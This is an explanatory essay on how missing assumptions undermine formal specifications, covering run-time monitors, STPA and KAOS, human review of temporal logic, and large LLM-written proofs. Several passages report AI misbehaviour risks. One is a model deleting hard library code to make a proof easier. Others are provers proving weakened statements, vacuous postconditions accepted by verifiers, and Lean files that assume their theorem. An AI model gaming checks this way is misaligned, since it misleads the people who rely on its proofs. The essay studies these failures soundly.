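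A controller can leave the environment free to meet its assumptions and still fail to make progress in the physical world. Conner and colleagues synthesised controllers that tell a robot which action to try next when an action succeeds or fails. When the assumption about retries was written in one way, some specifications were realizable, but their controllers could enter a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. They therefore search each finished controller for such cycles and do not install it if they find one.

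### How far the environment can deviate

Even a well-separated environment may break an assumption on its own. Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, asks how far it can depart from K before the requirement fails. Kang writes E for the expected environment and E′ for one that deviates from it. The system tolerates the deviation if

S, E′ ⊢ R

still holds. A deviation can be a sequence of actions that the expected environment would never produce, such as an operator skipping a step. The system's robustness is then the set of all such sequences under which R still holds.

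Kang's examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s after operators changed its settings quickly. Suppose a much simpler machine has a weak beam and a strong beam, and the strong one is safe only with a filter in place. Selecting a beam moves the filter at once, but the beam takes several seconds to change strength. R requires that the strong beam never fire without the filter. The machine starts on the weak setting, and a careful operator always waits for the beam to finish changing strength before firing.

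| Operator's actions | Does R hold? | ...and if the fire button works only once the beam has settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Select strong, select strong again, wait, fire | yes | yes |
| Select strong, fire | yes | yes |
| Select strong, wait, select weak, fire | **no** | yes |

In the third sequence, the filter has moved away while the beam is still strong. Disabling the fire button until the beam has settled adds this sequence to those the machine tolerates. The second sequence satisfies R in both designs, but in the first design the patient receives too small a dose, because a weak beam passes through a filter meant for a strong one. R does not rule out doses that are too small, so a robustness analysis can miss harm for the same reason a proof can.

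For a model with finitely many states, a program can compute the tolerated set by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which R has failed.
2. Mark every state from which the machine could reach a marked state by itself, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. Forbid every operator action that leads into a marked state.
4. Collect the action sequences that remain, and remove those the designers already expected.

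The result may contain infinitely many sequences, but the program can describe them with a finite state machine. Kang and colleagues built a tool that computes such sets and applied it to safety-critical user interfaces and network protocols. The tool handles only models made of discrete states, so it cannot analyse how likely a deviation is.

Designers also have to decide which deviations matter. Kang describes common human errors as changes to a sequence of actions. An omission drops an action, and a repetition performs it twice. Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for other deviations. No practical system can tolerate every deviation, and Kang thinks it unrealistic to expect a self-driving car to cope with a driver who is deliberately trying to hit it.

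The analysis covers only actions that appear in the model. A model of the 737 MAX with pilots, trim switches and a stabiliser could have included a pilot who reacts late, but if it left out the stick shaker and the other alerts, it would have given no reason to expect the delay.

### Watching the assumptions while the system runs

Some assumptions can only be checked while the system is in use. A run-time monitor is a program that checks inputs and events and reports when they contradict an assumption. Kang proposes that when the monitor detects a deviation the designers prepared for, such as a failed server, it should start the planned response, such as switching to a spare. For any other deviation, it would put the system into a safe state, for instance through an orderly shutdown.

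Boeing's revised MCAS does something similar. According to a Reuters report (Shepardson, 2019), an FAA official told Congress that the new version cannot operate if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so this check should have kept MCAS from activating on both. It would not catch two sensors that are wrong by the same amount. The assumption about pilots is harder to monitor than the one about sensors, but the revised design relies on it less because MCAS can activate only once unless the problem has gone away completely.

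Bloem and colleagues point out that no monitor can detect a violation of an "eventually" assumption, because the event may still happen. Engineers have to set a deadline before they can monitor the assumption for violations. To monitor whether a pilot takes "immediate action", for example, they would have to define "immediate" as a number of seconds.

Detecting a violation helps only if the system then responds sensibly, and A → G does not require it to. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for at most 100 planes at a time. When the 101st arrives, a controller that stops serving all the planes still satisfies the specification. A better controller would respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away. One way to demand this is to require the system to keep its guarantees through up to k violations, as long as it then has enough time without violations to recover.

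Other methods change the specification after a violation. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) separates assumptions about what a robot's skills achieve from "hard" assumptions. If a skill has a different effect from the one assumed, the repair may revise the assumptions about skills but not the hard ones. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) also adapts a specification after the environment has violated it. Such methods can keep a machine working, but somebody has to decide beforehand which parts of the specification the repair may weaken.

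A monitor also needs independent evidence about the world. On Lufthansa 2904, the computers inferred from compressed shock absorbers that the aircraft was on the runway. Checking that assumption in flight would have required a second way to detect the runway, which the designers could also have used to unlock the reversers.

A monitor cannot check an assumption that nobody has written down. seL4's developers list their hardware assumptions, so someone who builds a product on the kernel can test them. Boeing's list omitted the assumption that pilots would face a runaway stabiliser without other alarms. Kang's fallback for unexpected deviations helps a little, because designers do not have to foresee each one, but it works only for events that the monitor records and compares with a model of normal behaviour. A monitor that recorded only stabiliser movements and trim commands could have detected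 that the pilots were responding late, but not that they were dividing their attention among several alarms.

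## Drawing unstated requirements out of people

An experienced pilot could have told Boeing's engineers that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor sets off several alarms at once. Engineers have to get such knowledge from the people who have it. "What have we forgotten?" is too broad to help much, so several methods use narrower questions.

### Starting from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the harm that a system's owners want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause it. It takes a rough design and produces a list of safety requirements. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the problems that STPA can help anticipate. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is meant for engineers starting on a real project.

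Consider a simple infusion pump, which pushes a drug from a bag into a patient's vein. A nurse enters the dose per hour and the drug's concentration, and the pump's controller calculates how fast to run the motor. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The owners list what they cannot accept losing, here the patient's life or health. The list can also include money, as in the chemical reactor exercise by Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*. The analysts then list the hazards, which the Finnish research institute VTT defines as states that precede a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For the pump, these are too much drug, too little drug, and air in the vein.
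2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who commands what and what information comes back. The nurse commands the controller, which commands the motor. Sensors report to the controller, and a display reports to the nurse.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it can be unsafe.
4. **Causal scenarios.** For each unsafe action, they work out how it could come about.

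The four ways in step 3, as listed in *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, give these results for the command "run the motor":

| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not run the motor although the patient needs the drug | Too little drug |
| Unsafe when given | The controller runs the motor while there is air in the tube | Air in the vein |
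| Too early or too late | The controller runs the motor before the nurse has confirmed the concentration of a new bag | Too much or too little drug |
| Too short or too long | The controller keeps the motor running after the patient has received the full dose | Too much drug |

A scenario for the third row might go as follows. A doctor prescribes 2 milligrams an hour. The bag contains 1 milligram per millilitre, so the pump delivers 2 millilitres an hour. When the bag runs out, the nurse replaces it with one that contains 5 milligrams per millilitre. The controller still has the old concentration in memory and keeps delivering 2 millilitres an hour, so the patient now receives 10 milligrams, five times the prescribed dose. This leads to a requirement:

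*After the nurse replaces the bag, the pump must not run until the nurse has confirmed the concentration of the new one.*

Every part of the pump works correctly in this scenario, and a proof that the controller divides the dose by the stored concentration would still be valid. Slides from INCOSE, the international systems engineering society, distinguish unsafe systems from unreliable ones because preventing every component failure would not prevent such an accident.

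The new requirement works only if the controller can detect a new bag, for example through a switch on the pump's door. It also relies on an assumption about people, as Boeing's assessment did, because the nurse might press "confirm" without reading the label.

STPA calls the controller's stored picture of the outside world its process model. *STPA Introduction*, a set of slides by Thomas (2024), uses Mars Polar Lander as an example. The false touchdown signal put "on the ground" into the process model of the lander's computer.

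The fourth step depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck and partly to make gaps easier to notice. But an analyst who leaves something out of the control structure, such as the pharmacist who supplies the bags, may never examine that part.

### Negating a goal

KAOS, a method developed by Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues, starts with a goal instead of a loss. The analysts negate the goal and look for conditions, called obstacles, that would make the negation true. If G is the goal and K is the domain knowledge, then O is an obstacle if

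O, K ⊢ ¬G

and O does not contradict K.

Suppose the goal for the pump is that the patient receives the prescribed dose whenever the pump is running. Its negation is that at some moment the pump is running and the patient receives a different dose. According to K, the dose per hour equals the flow times the concentration. The dose can therefore be wrong if the flow is wrong, perhaps because the tube leaks, or if the stored concentration differs from the one in the bag. The concentrations could differ because the nurse mistyped the value or changed the bag, or because the pharmacy mislabeled the bag.

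The analysts refine each obstacle until it is specific enough for them to judge its likelihood and choose a response. They can prevent it, make it rarer, limit the damage or weaken the goal. Preventing the obstacle "the nurse changed the bag" leads to the same requirement as the STPA scenario.

STPA's table directs attention to the timing of each command, while negating the goal in KAOS leads quickly to causes outside the machine, such as the wrong label. Both methods depend on the hazards or goals they start from. If nobody names air in the vein as a hazard or states a goal about it, neither method will produce a requirement to detect it. KAOS can also miss an obstacle because of a false assumption in K. If K includes the assumption that labels are always right, a wrong label contradicts K and does not count as an obstacle.

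### General criteria

In 1991, Matthew Jaffe, Nancy Leveson and colleagues published general criteria for the requirements of software that controls physical processes. An engineer compares the written requirements with each criterion, and every failure points to something missing. Three of the criteria concern time:

- **Missing input:** The requirements must state what the software does if an expected input does not arrive. For example, the pump might have to stop if its flow sensor falls silent.
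- **Old data:** The requirements must limit how long the software may use each input. Such a limit could have kept Mars Polar Lander from acting at 40 metres on a touchdown signal from 1,500 metres.
- **Restart:** After starting or resuming, the software must bring its record of the outside world up to date. Somebody may have changed the bag while the pump was off.

The criteria also require a response to every input in every state, much like the coverage check on tables. Applying them takes less imagination than using STPA or KAOS because experts have already worked out which questions to ask. But a general list cannot include facts specific to how a particular system is used. For example, some infusion pumps let patients press a button for an extra dose, and a nurse may know that relatives sometimes press it while the patient is asleep.

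Engineers have little experimental evidence for choosing among these methods. Supporters of a method often illustrate it with a famous accident, but an analyst who already knows the cause can find it with almost any method.

### Asking about particular cases

People who cannot state a rule may still recognise a case where it gives the wrong result. If a requirement has two possible readings, a solver can search for an input that one reading accepts and the other rejects. A person then decides what should happen in that case, which eliminates one of the readings. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two readings are equivalent.

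*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model's postcondition for it requires that, if the answer is "yes", the list contains two *unequal* numbers closer together than the threshold. The postcondition therefore rejects "yes" for the list 3, 3 and a threshold of 0.5, although that is the correct answer and a customer could say so without reading any logic.

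The postcondition restricts only the answer "yes", so it accepts the wrong answer "no" for the list 1.0, 1.1 and the same threshold. A function that always answers "no" would satisfy it.

Engineers can keep such cases as tests for the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes this approach for 110 programs. Its tests include statements that should fail, and if the verifier accepts one, the language model has to try again. The tests exposed wrong postconditions even where the verifier had accepted the code.

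Examples can also help people write a specification. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports on a 2025 seminar where Daniel Neider presented "sketching". An engineer writes the easy parts of a temporal formula and supplies examples of good and bad behaviour, and an algorithm fills in the rest. In *CEDAR* (2026), an expert taught a program three rules for an agent in Minecraft by correcting its mistakes. The rule "sleep at night" took eight corrections, and the other two took five and four. The researchers, one of whom was the expert, warn that a wrong correction can teach the program a wrong rule.

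Seeing examples does not always help people repair a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents a tool that shows runs satisfying a formula, so that the formula's writer can compare them with what they intended. The tool's developers found it useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, even though they already knew logic. But in a large study that Alcino Cunha presented at the 2025 seminar, students who wrote specifications received several kinds of hints, including counterexamples. Only hints that marked the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance, and none improved what they remembered later. Repairing a formula is harder than judging a single case, so the study does not rule out that asking customers about cases could help.

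### Structured English

A customer may also need to read the requirements as a whole. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, restricts English to a few sentence patterns that begin with fixed words:

- WHEN the nurse replaces the bag, THE pump SHALL stop the motor.
- WHILE the concentration is unconfirmed, THE pump SHALL keep the motor off.
- IF the tube contains air, THEN THE pump SHALL stop the motor and sound an alarm.

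Writers use IF and THEN only for unwanted situations. This pattern encourages them to consider what can go wrong, but it does not list the possible problems.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) gives each sentence an exact meaning by translating it into temporal logic. Each sentence has separate fields, including condition, component, timing and response. A writer might require the pump to stop "within 1 second" of detecting air. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", which permits the same unlimited delay as the earlier turnstile formula. The separate timing field at least makes the missing deadline easier to notice.

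Drop-down menus prevent typing errors but restrict the language further, because people can express only what the menus offer. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a query tool that uses menus because its developers thought temporal logic too hard for lay users. They based the menus on common patterns in questions that people had typed freely in pilot studies.

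### Automated questions in Kiro

Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon, combines structured English with questions about cases. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, the vendor's own account, the analysis works like this:

1. A language model rewrites vague requirements as testable EARS sentences and adds requirements for situations that the original left out.
2. A language model translates each sentence into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent.
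3. If nearly all the translations agree, Kiro accepts the most common one. If a few readings dominate, the solver finds a situation in which the top two differ, and the user chooses between them. If the translations scatter widely, the sentence needs rewording.
4. The solver searches for conflicts and gaps and generates examples of behaviour that the requirements allow or forbid. A language model selects the surprising ones for the user to confirm.

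In one example, a requirement for a platform where owners manage rental properties was to "remove the record" when a property is deleted, while another was to keep the record for audits. Kiro can ask the user whether to delete the record entirely or only hide it.

In the same example, the language model considered what could prevent a deletion and added three requirements. One blocks the deletion of any property with active leases. The owner's stated purpose was to remove properties "I no longer manage", but this requirement would stop an owner who has sold a building with its tenants from deleting it. Somebody still has to check the requirement, even though it sounds sensible, because it came from the model and not from an owner.

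Comparing translations has a similar limit. If they all agree, the model translates the sentence consistently, but perhaps not in the way the owner meant. Kiro also lets users have a language model answer the questions, and then the answers contain no new information from a person.

Kiro acknowledges that extracting implicit domain knowledge needs more work. For example, people in the business know that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it, so they don't write it down. Without that fact, the solver may report conflicts in situations that cannot occur. Kiro gives no figures for how many faults its analysis finds or misses.

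### How well people read formal specifications

Many projects also rely on a person to read the formal specification and approve it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying this after two of them attended a robotics talk. The speaker made a mistake while explaining temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first surveyed 90 students to find revealing questions, then tested three more groups. Most of the questions were about short formulas describing coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. Participants translated some formulas into English and some English sentences into formulas.

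| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a course of 57 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used temporal logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

One task was to express "The red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". A common wrong answer required the light to be on in some state and off in every later state. This also permits a light that flashes several times before staying off. Both students and researchers made this mistake.

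Some people also took a formula to mean that a red light blinks forever, when it requires only that every state with the light on be followed by one with it off and then another with it on. A light that never comes on satisfies the formula vacuously, and a reviewer with this misconception would approve the formula for a warning light that has to blink.

The survey tested isolated formulas, whereas Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a specification would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The specification limited how the blue team could move and was written in signal temporal logic, which can set limits on numbers and times. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

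On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when one permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew formal methods well were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

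Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. A person has to consider every plan a specification permits before approving it, but Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped after finding one winning plan.

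### Attempts at better presentation

In *STL*, a follow-up with 55 people and a similar game, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make participants explore the permitted plans. Two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that met a specification before approving it, or one losing path that met it before rejecting it. Only one of the two groups learned whether its paths met the specification.

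| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew paths and got feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Only answered | 62% | 20 minutes |

Guessing would have given 50%. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but no group had more than 18 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The exercise was also limited because three winning paths do not rule out a losing one. Participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification had often drawn paths that met it. However, this study did not find that people did worse on invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on the task.

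Simpler formulas seem to be easier to understand, though readers still have to notice what a formula leaves out. In an experiment with 181 people that Shahar Maoz described at the 2025 seminar, removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that most improved comprehension. A second experiment with 57 people supported a program that rewrites formulas in this way. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, had already found that wording and negation affect how people reason about formal expressions.

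Training might also help. *Tempus fugit* (2026) describes a computer game that teaches people to read temporal logic, but nobody has yet measured how much players learn from it. Even experts can find formal notation hard to understand. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at the engineering company Bosch, five of 11 formal-methods experts found it hard and three found it easy.

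Kaufman and Murali tested explanations in ordinary language by showing 86 Python programmers functions with postconditions written by language models, some with a comment explaining the postcondition. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident about both. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Vague explanations, which left out part of the postcondition, led to lower accuracy than exact ones and made programmers more confident than no explanation did. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

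These figures mostly concern postconditions that are too strict, not ones that omit requirements. The study counted a postcondition as incorrect if it rejected a right answer, a fault that a failed proof often exposes. Programmers also rated how complete the correct postconditions were, which is more relevant to omissions. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with a score based on how many faulty programs each postcondition rejects. The programmers could tell strong specifications from weak ones slightly better than chance, but not well enough to make a single rating reliable.

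### How much an approval is worth

For a rough idea of how much one approval adds, suppose that 20% of the postconditions a team receives are incorrect in the study's sense. A programmer who performs as in the study will approve 74% of the correct ones, but will reject only 49% of the incorrect ones and approve the other 51%. Approval therefore lowers the chance that a postcondition is incorrect from 20% to about 15%, a reduction of only a quarter.

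More reviewers help only if they notice different faults. In the study, only 10% of participants recognised the incorrect postcondition for a function that returns the elements two lists share, so a second or third reviewer would probably have missed it too.

Professional reviewers may do better than participants in an online survey, who spent about two minutes on each question. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a reviewer who compared Lean specifications with the problem descriptions. The reviewer followed a set of questions based on the acceptance criteria and used no language model. Of the 14 specifications known to contain errors, the review alone exposed nine. All nine had already passed a proof, because the proof compared the postcondition with an executable version that contained the same mistake. Proof attempts exposed some errors that the reviewer missed, so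 neither check could replace the other, and an unknown number of errors may have escaped both.

Better tools can also make reviewers too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed people a specification of an AI agent's task and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their false confidence increased.

A team that depends on human review should therefore ask reviewers for more than a signature, such as answers to specific questions and a record of the failures they looked for. One participant in the study by Hurley and colleagues imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and searched for any permitted way for it to get caught. The researchers suggest that software could find such borderline cases and show them to the reviewer, but they have not tested this.

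A team could also plant faults in a specification and count how many its reviewers find. This would measure how carefully the reviewers read, but only for kinds of faults the team has already thought of.

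## When language models write the specification and the proof

People spent roughly 20 person-years verifying the seL4 kernel. In 2026, language models wrote much longer proofs in days or weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic used an internal research model to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, although mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. The proof has 13 million lines.

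Nobody needs to read the proof itself. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that a language model's mistakes in a proof don't matter, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. But the checker accepts any statement that has a valid proof, even if it isn't the one people wanted. This is a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement fits on one line and mathematicians know it. Anthropic also compared its version of the statement with the one already in Lean's mathematical library. Software specifications are usually longer, and there is often no second version to compare them with.

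*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a typical case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a software kit and received 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but add that it doesn't show the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Berry's old worry about automation also applies, since people who no longer struggle with a proof have one less chance to notice a missing requirement.

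### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method in detail and criticises it.

Nobody wrote specifications for this project by hand. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tests the libraries with fuzz harnesses, small programs that pass random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. The project turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems:

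1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof for the proof assistant Rocq, which checks it.
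4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new statement for the patched program.

According to the theorem, the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion, regardless of how the modelled operating system responds or where the program's data are in memory. The models cover only single-threaded programs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, according to Lim and colleagues.

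The project also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

"Never crashes" is a weak specification, because a library that does nothing also satisfies it. When Claude patches a library, it could make the proof easier by deleting the difficult code. The project therefore penalises patches, rewards Claude for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs all patches for auditing. Some harnesses also test for more than crashes, for example that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and the proof then covers this property too.

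The proofs cover RISC-V programs with extra checks, while most users run programs for other processors without those checks. Many bugs in the source code would show up on any processor, so the proofs are still good evidence about the libraries. But they don't cover mistakes that a compiler makes only when it compiles for another processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. The security company Zellic has published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof about the complete run of a 64-bit x86 Linux program of this kind.

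### One sequence of calls

Lim and colleagues' main objection is that a fuzz harness typically uses a library in only one way. They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The library should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it wrongly limits each request to the stream's *total* size. Suppose a stream has 64 bytes:

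1. A program asks for 40 bytes and receives the first 40.
2. It asks for another 40. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than the total of 64, so the library copies 40.
3. The last 16 of these bytes come from memory beyond the end of the stream.

The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the number of bytes remaining equals the total, so the library's limit is correct. The theorem is therefore true for every input up to 64 MB, although any program that reads in two steps could trigger the bug.

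Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which treat the input bytes as instructions for a sequence of calls. One input might mean "open, read 40, read 40, close", while another might open two streams at once. The harness leaves out calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. A proof that the harness never crashes therefore covers every program that follows the rules. The researchers have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. The proofs are harder because they must account for arbitrarily long sequences of calls and the state the library keeps between calls.

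The library's rules become part of the specification. A language model extracted them from the code and documentation, and the researchers checked the resulting harnesses by hand. An overly strict rule would hide bugs. For example, if the model extracted a rule that a program may read only once from each stream, the new harness would miss the same bug as the old one.

### Signal's protocol

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the proofs are over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million from the research paper.

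According to EconoTimes, the agents verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's library, to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. The proofs do not cover the whole library.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | One test program for Signal's library |
| Processor model | RISC-V | 64-bit Arm |
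| Property | No crashes, memory errors or failed assertions | Security of one-to-one sessions and messages |
| Main limits | Inputs under 64 MB; only the calls in the test programs | No key generation; assumptions about the cryptography |

The project used two kinds of security proof. A symbolic proof, which assumes perfect cryptography, shows that the initial handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer. Computational proofs, which make specific assumptions about the cryptographic building blocks, address whether messages stay confidential and authentic against attackers with ordinary computers, including messages sent before or after an attacker steals a key. The guarantee against quantum attackers is therefore narrower and relies on a more idealised model.

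The proofs leave out key generation, so they would still be valid if a phone generated keys that an attacker could guess. They also cover only one processor type. The decryption failures in Signal were caused by a mismatch between versions of the libcrux code for different processors, and a proof about one version might not reveal such a mismatch.

The system relies on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and Arm instruction descriptions that are not themselves proved correct. This is far less for people to review than the full proofs, but still more than twice the length of seL4's verified C code. The agents also flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

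As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This mutation test with real faults shows that the theorems were strong enough to rule out both bugs. It shows less about kinds of faults that nobody has yet found in Signal.

### An Erdős problem that lost a condition

In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The proof was valid, but the formal statement was much easier than the original problem.

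The problem concerns several different whole-number bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using each power at most once.

In the version Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of each base. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the available numbers are therefore 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By a known theorem, sums from such a list produce every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it.

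This condition is easy to check. Let y be any later number in the list, and for each base d let dᵐ be its first power that is not below y. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (y − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least y − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So y is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it, and the theorem applies.

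The original 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li also asked whether this works without the small powers, including the 1s, if the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, each base contributes 1 less to the sum, and the argument fails. This harder version was still open after Aristotle's proof. Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had omitted a key condition in two of the three papers that state the problem.

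The condition had therefore disappeared from the prose before anyone wrote a formal statement, and even a perfect translation into Lean would have lacked it. Translation can also introduce errors. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports 28 corrections to formal statements in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. The official dataset now includes all 28 corrections.

A Lean file can also compile without proving the statement it appears to prove. As *AXLE* (2026) explains, Lean lets users add their own axioms and notation, so a file could assume the theorem. AXLE's checking tool rejects any axiom outside a short list of standard ones. Such tools can detect cheating, but Aristotle's proof of the easier statement would have passed because it didn't cheat.

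Models do not always prove the easier statement. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which a mistake in the trusted base had weakened a theorem, but Claude still proved the stronger version from the company's research paper. For problem 124, by contrast, a prover would have had to look up the 1996 paper to discover that anything was missing from the statement.

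### Accepted programs with almost nothing to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) tests what it means when a language model's program passes verification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem.

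Each accepted program went through two checks. The first was whether it had any postcondition. The second was whether at least one postcondition referred to a predicate or function defined in a separate specification. For example, the specification might define a predicate "MaxCorrect", which is true if a number is the largest in a list. A program with a postcondition that names "MaxCorrect" would pass the second check.

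| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that names something in the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The low figures probably come from the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the earlier system. The example in the prompt has no postcondition, only test statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. The verifier still proved other properties, such as termination. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate rather than the earlier system.

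Of the 1,640 attempts at HumanEval programs, 92.6% passed the basic tests, but only 1,270 passed an extended set. The verifier had accepted 1,625, so at least 355 accepted programs failed the extended tests.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification that names no predicate is not necessarily vacuous. For a function that should double a number x, the postcondition "the result equals 2x" is complete, but it fails the check for a predicate. A postcondition that names a predicate passes even if that predicate is always true. The 1.9% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 98.1% of specifications were empty. The 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs without any postcondition are stronger evidence of empty specifications, because Dafny had no stated requirement about their results to prove.

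The researchers' own system, VCG, makes the link to the specification compulsory. Separate agents write the specification, the program and the proof, and VCG rejects a component if no postcondition refers to the specification. They tested it on problems whose final programs are in Rust, which let them require proofs for every component. Some verified programs still failed hidden tests:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
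|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Programs with every component verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

If the proof, the translation into Rust and the tests are all correct, a failure means the specification allowed a wrong result. But the failures could also come from errors in the translation, in how the components fit together, or in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause.

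Hidden tests also miss many faulty specifications, because a correct program can pass them however weak its specification is. The researchers therefore tested the specifications themselves for the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 of the specifications (40.7%) passed every check, which covered both preconditions and postconditions. This is the study's most direct evidence that one can infer little about a specification's quality from a proof and passed tests.

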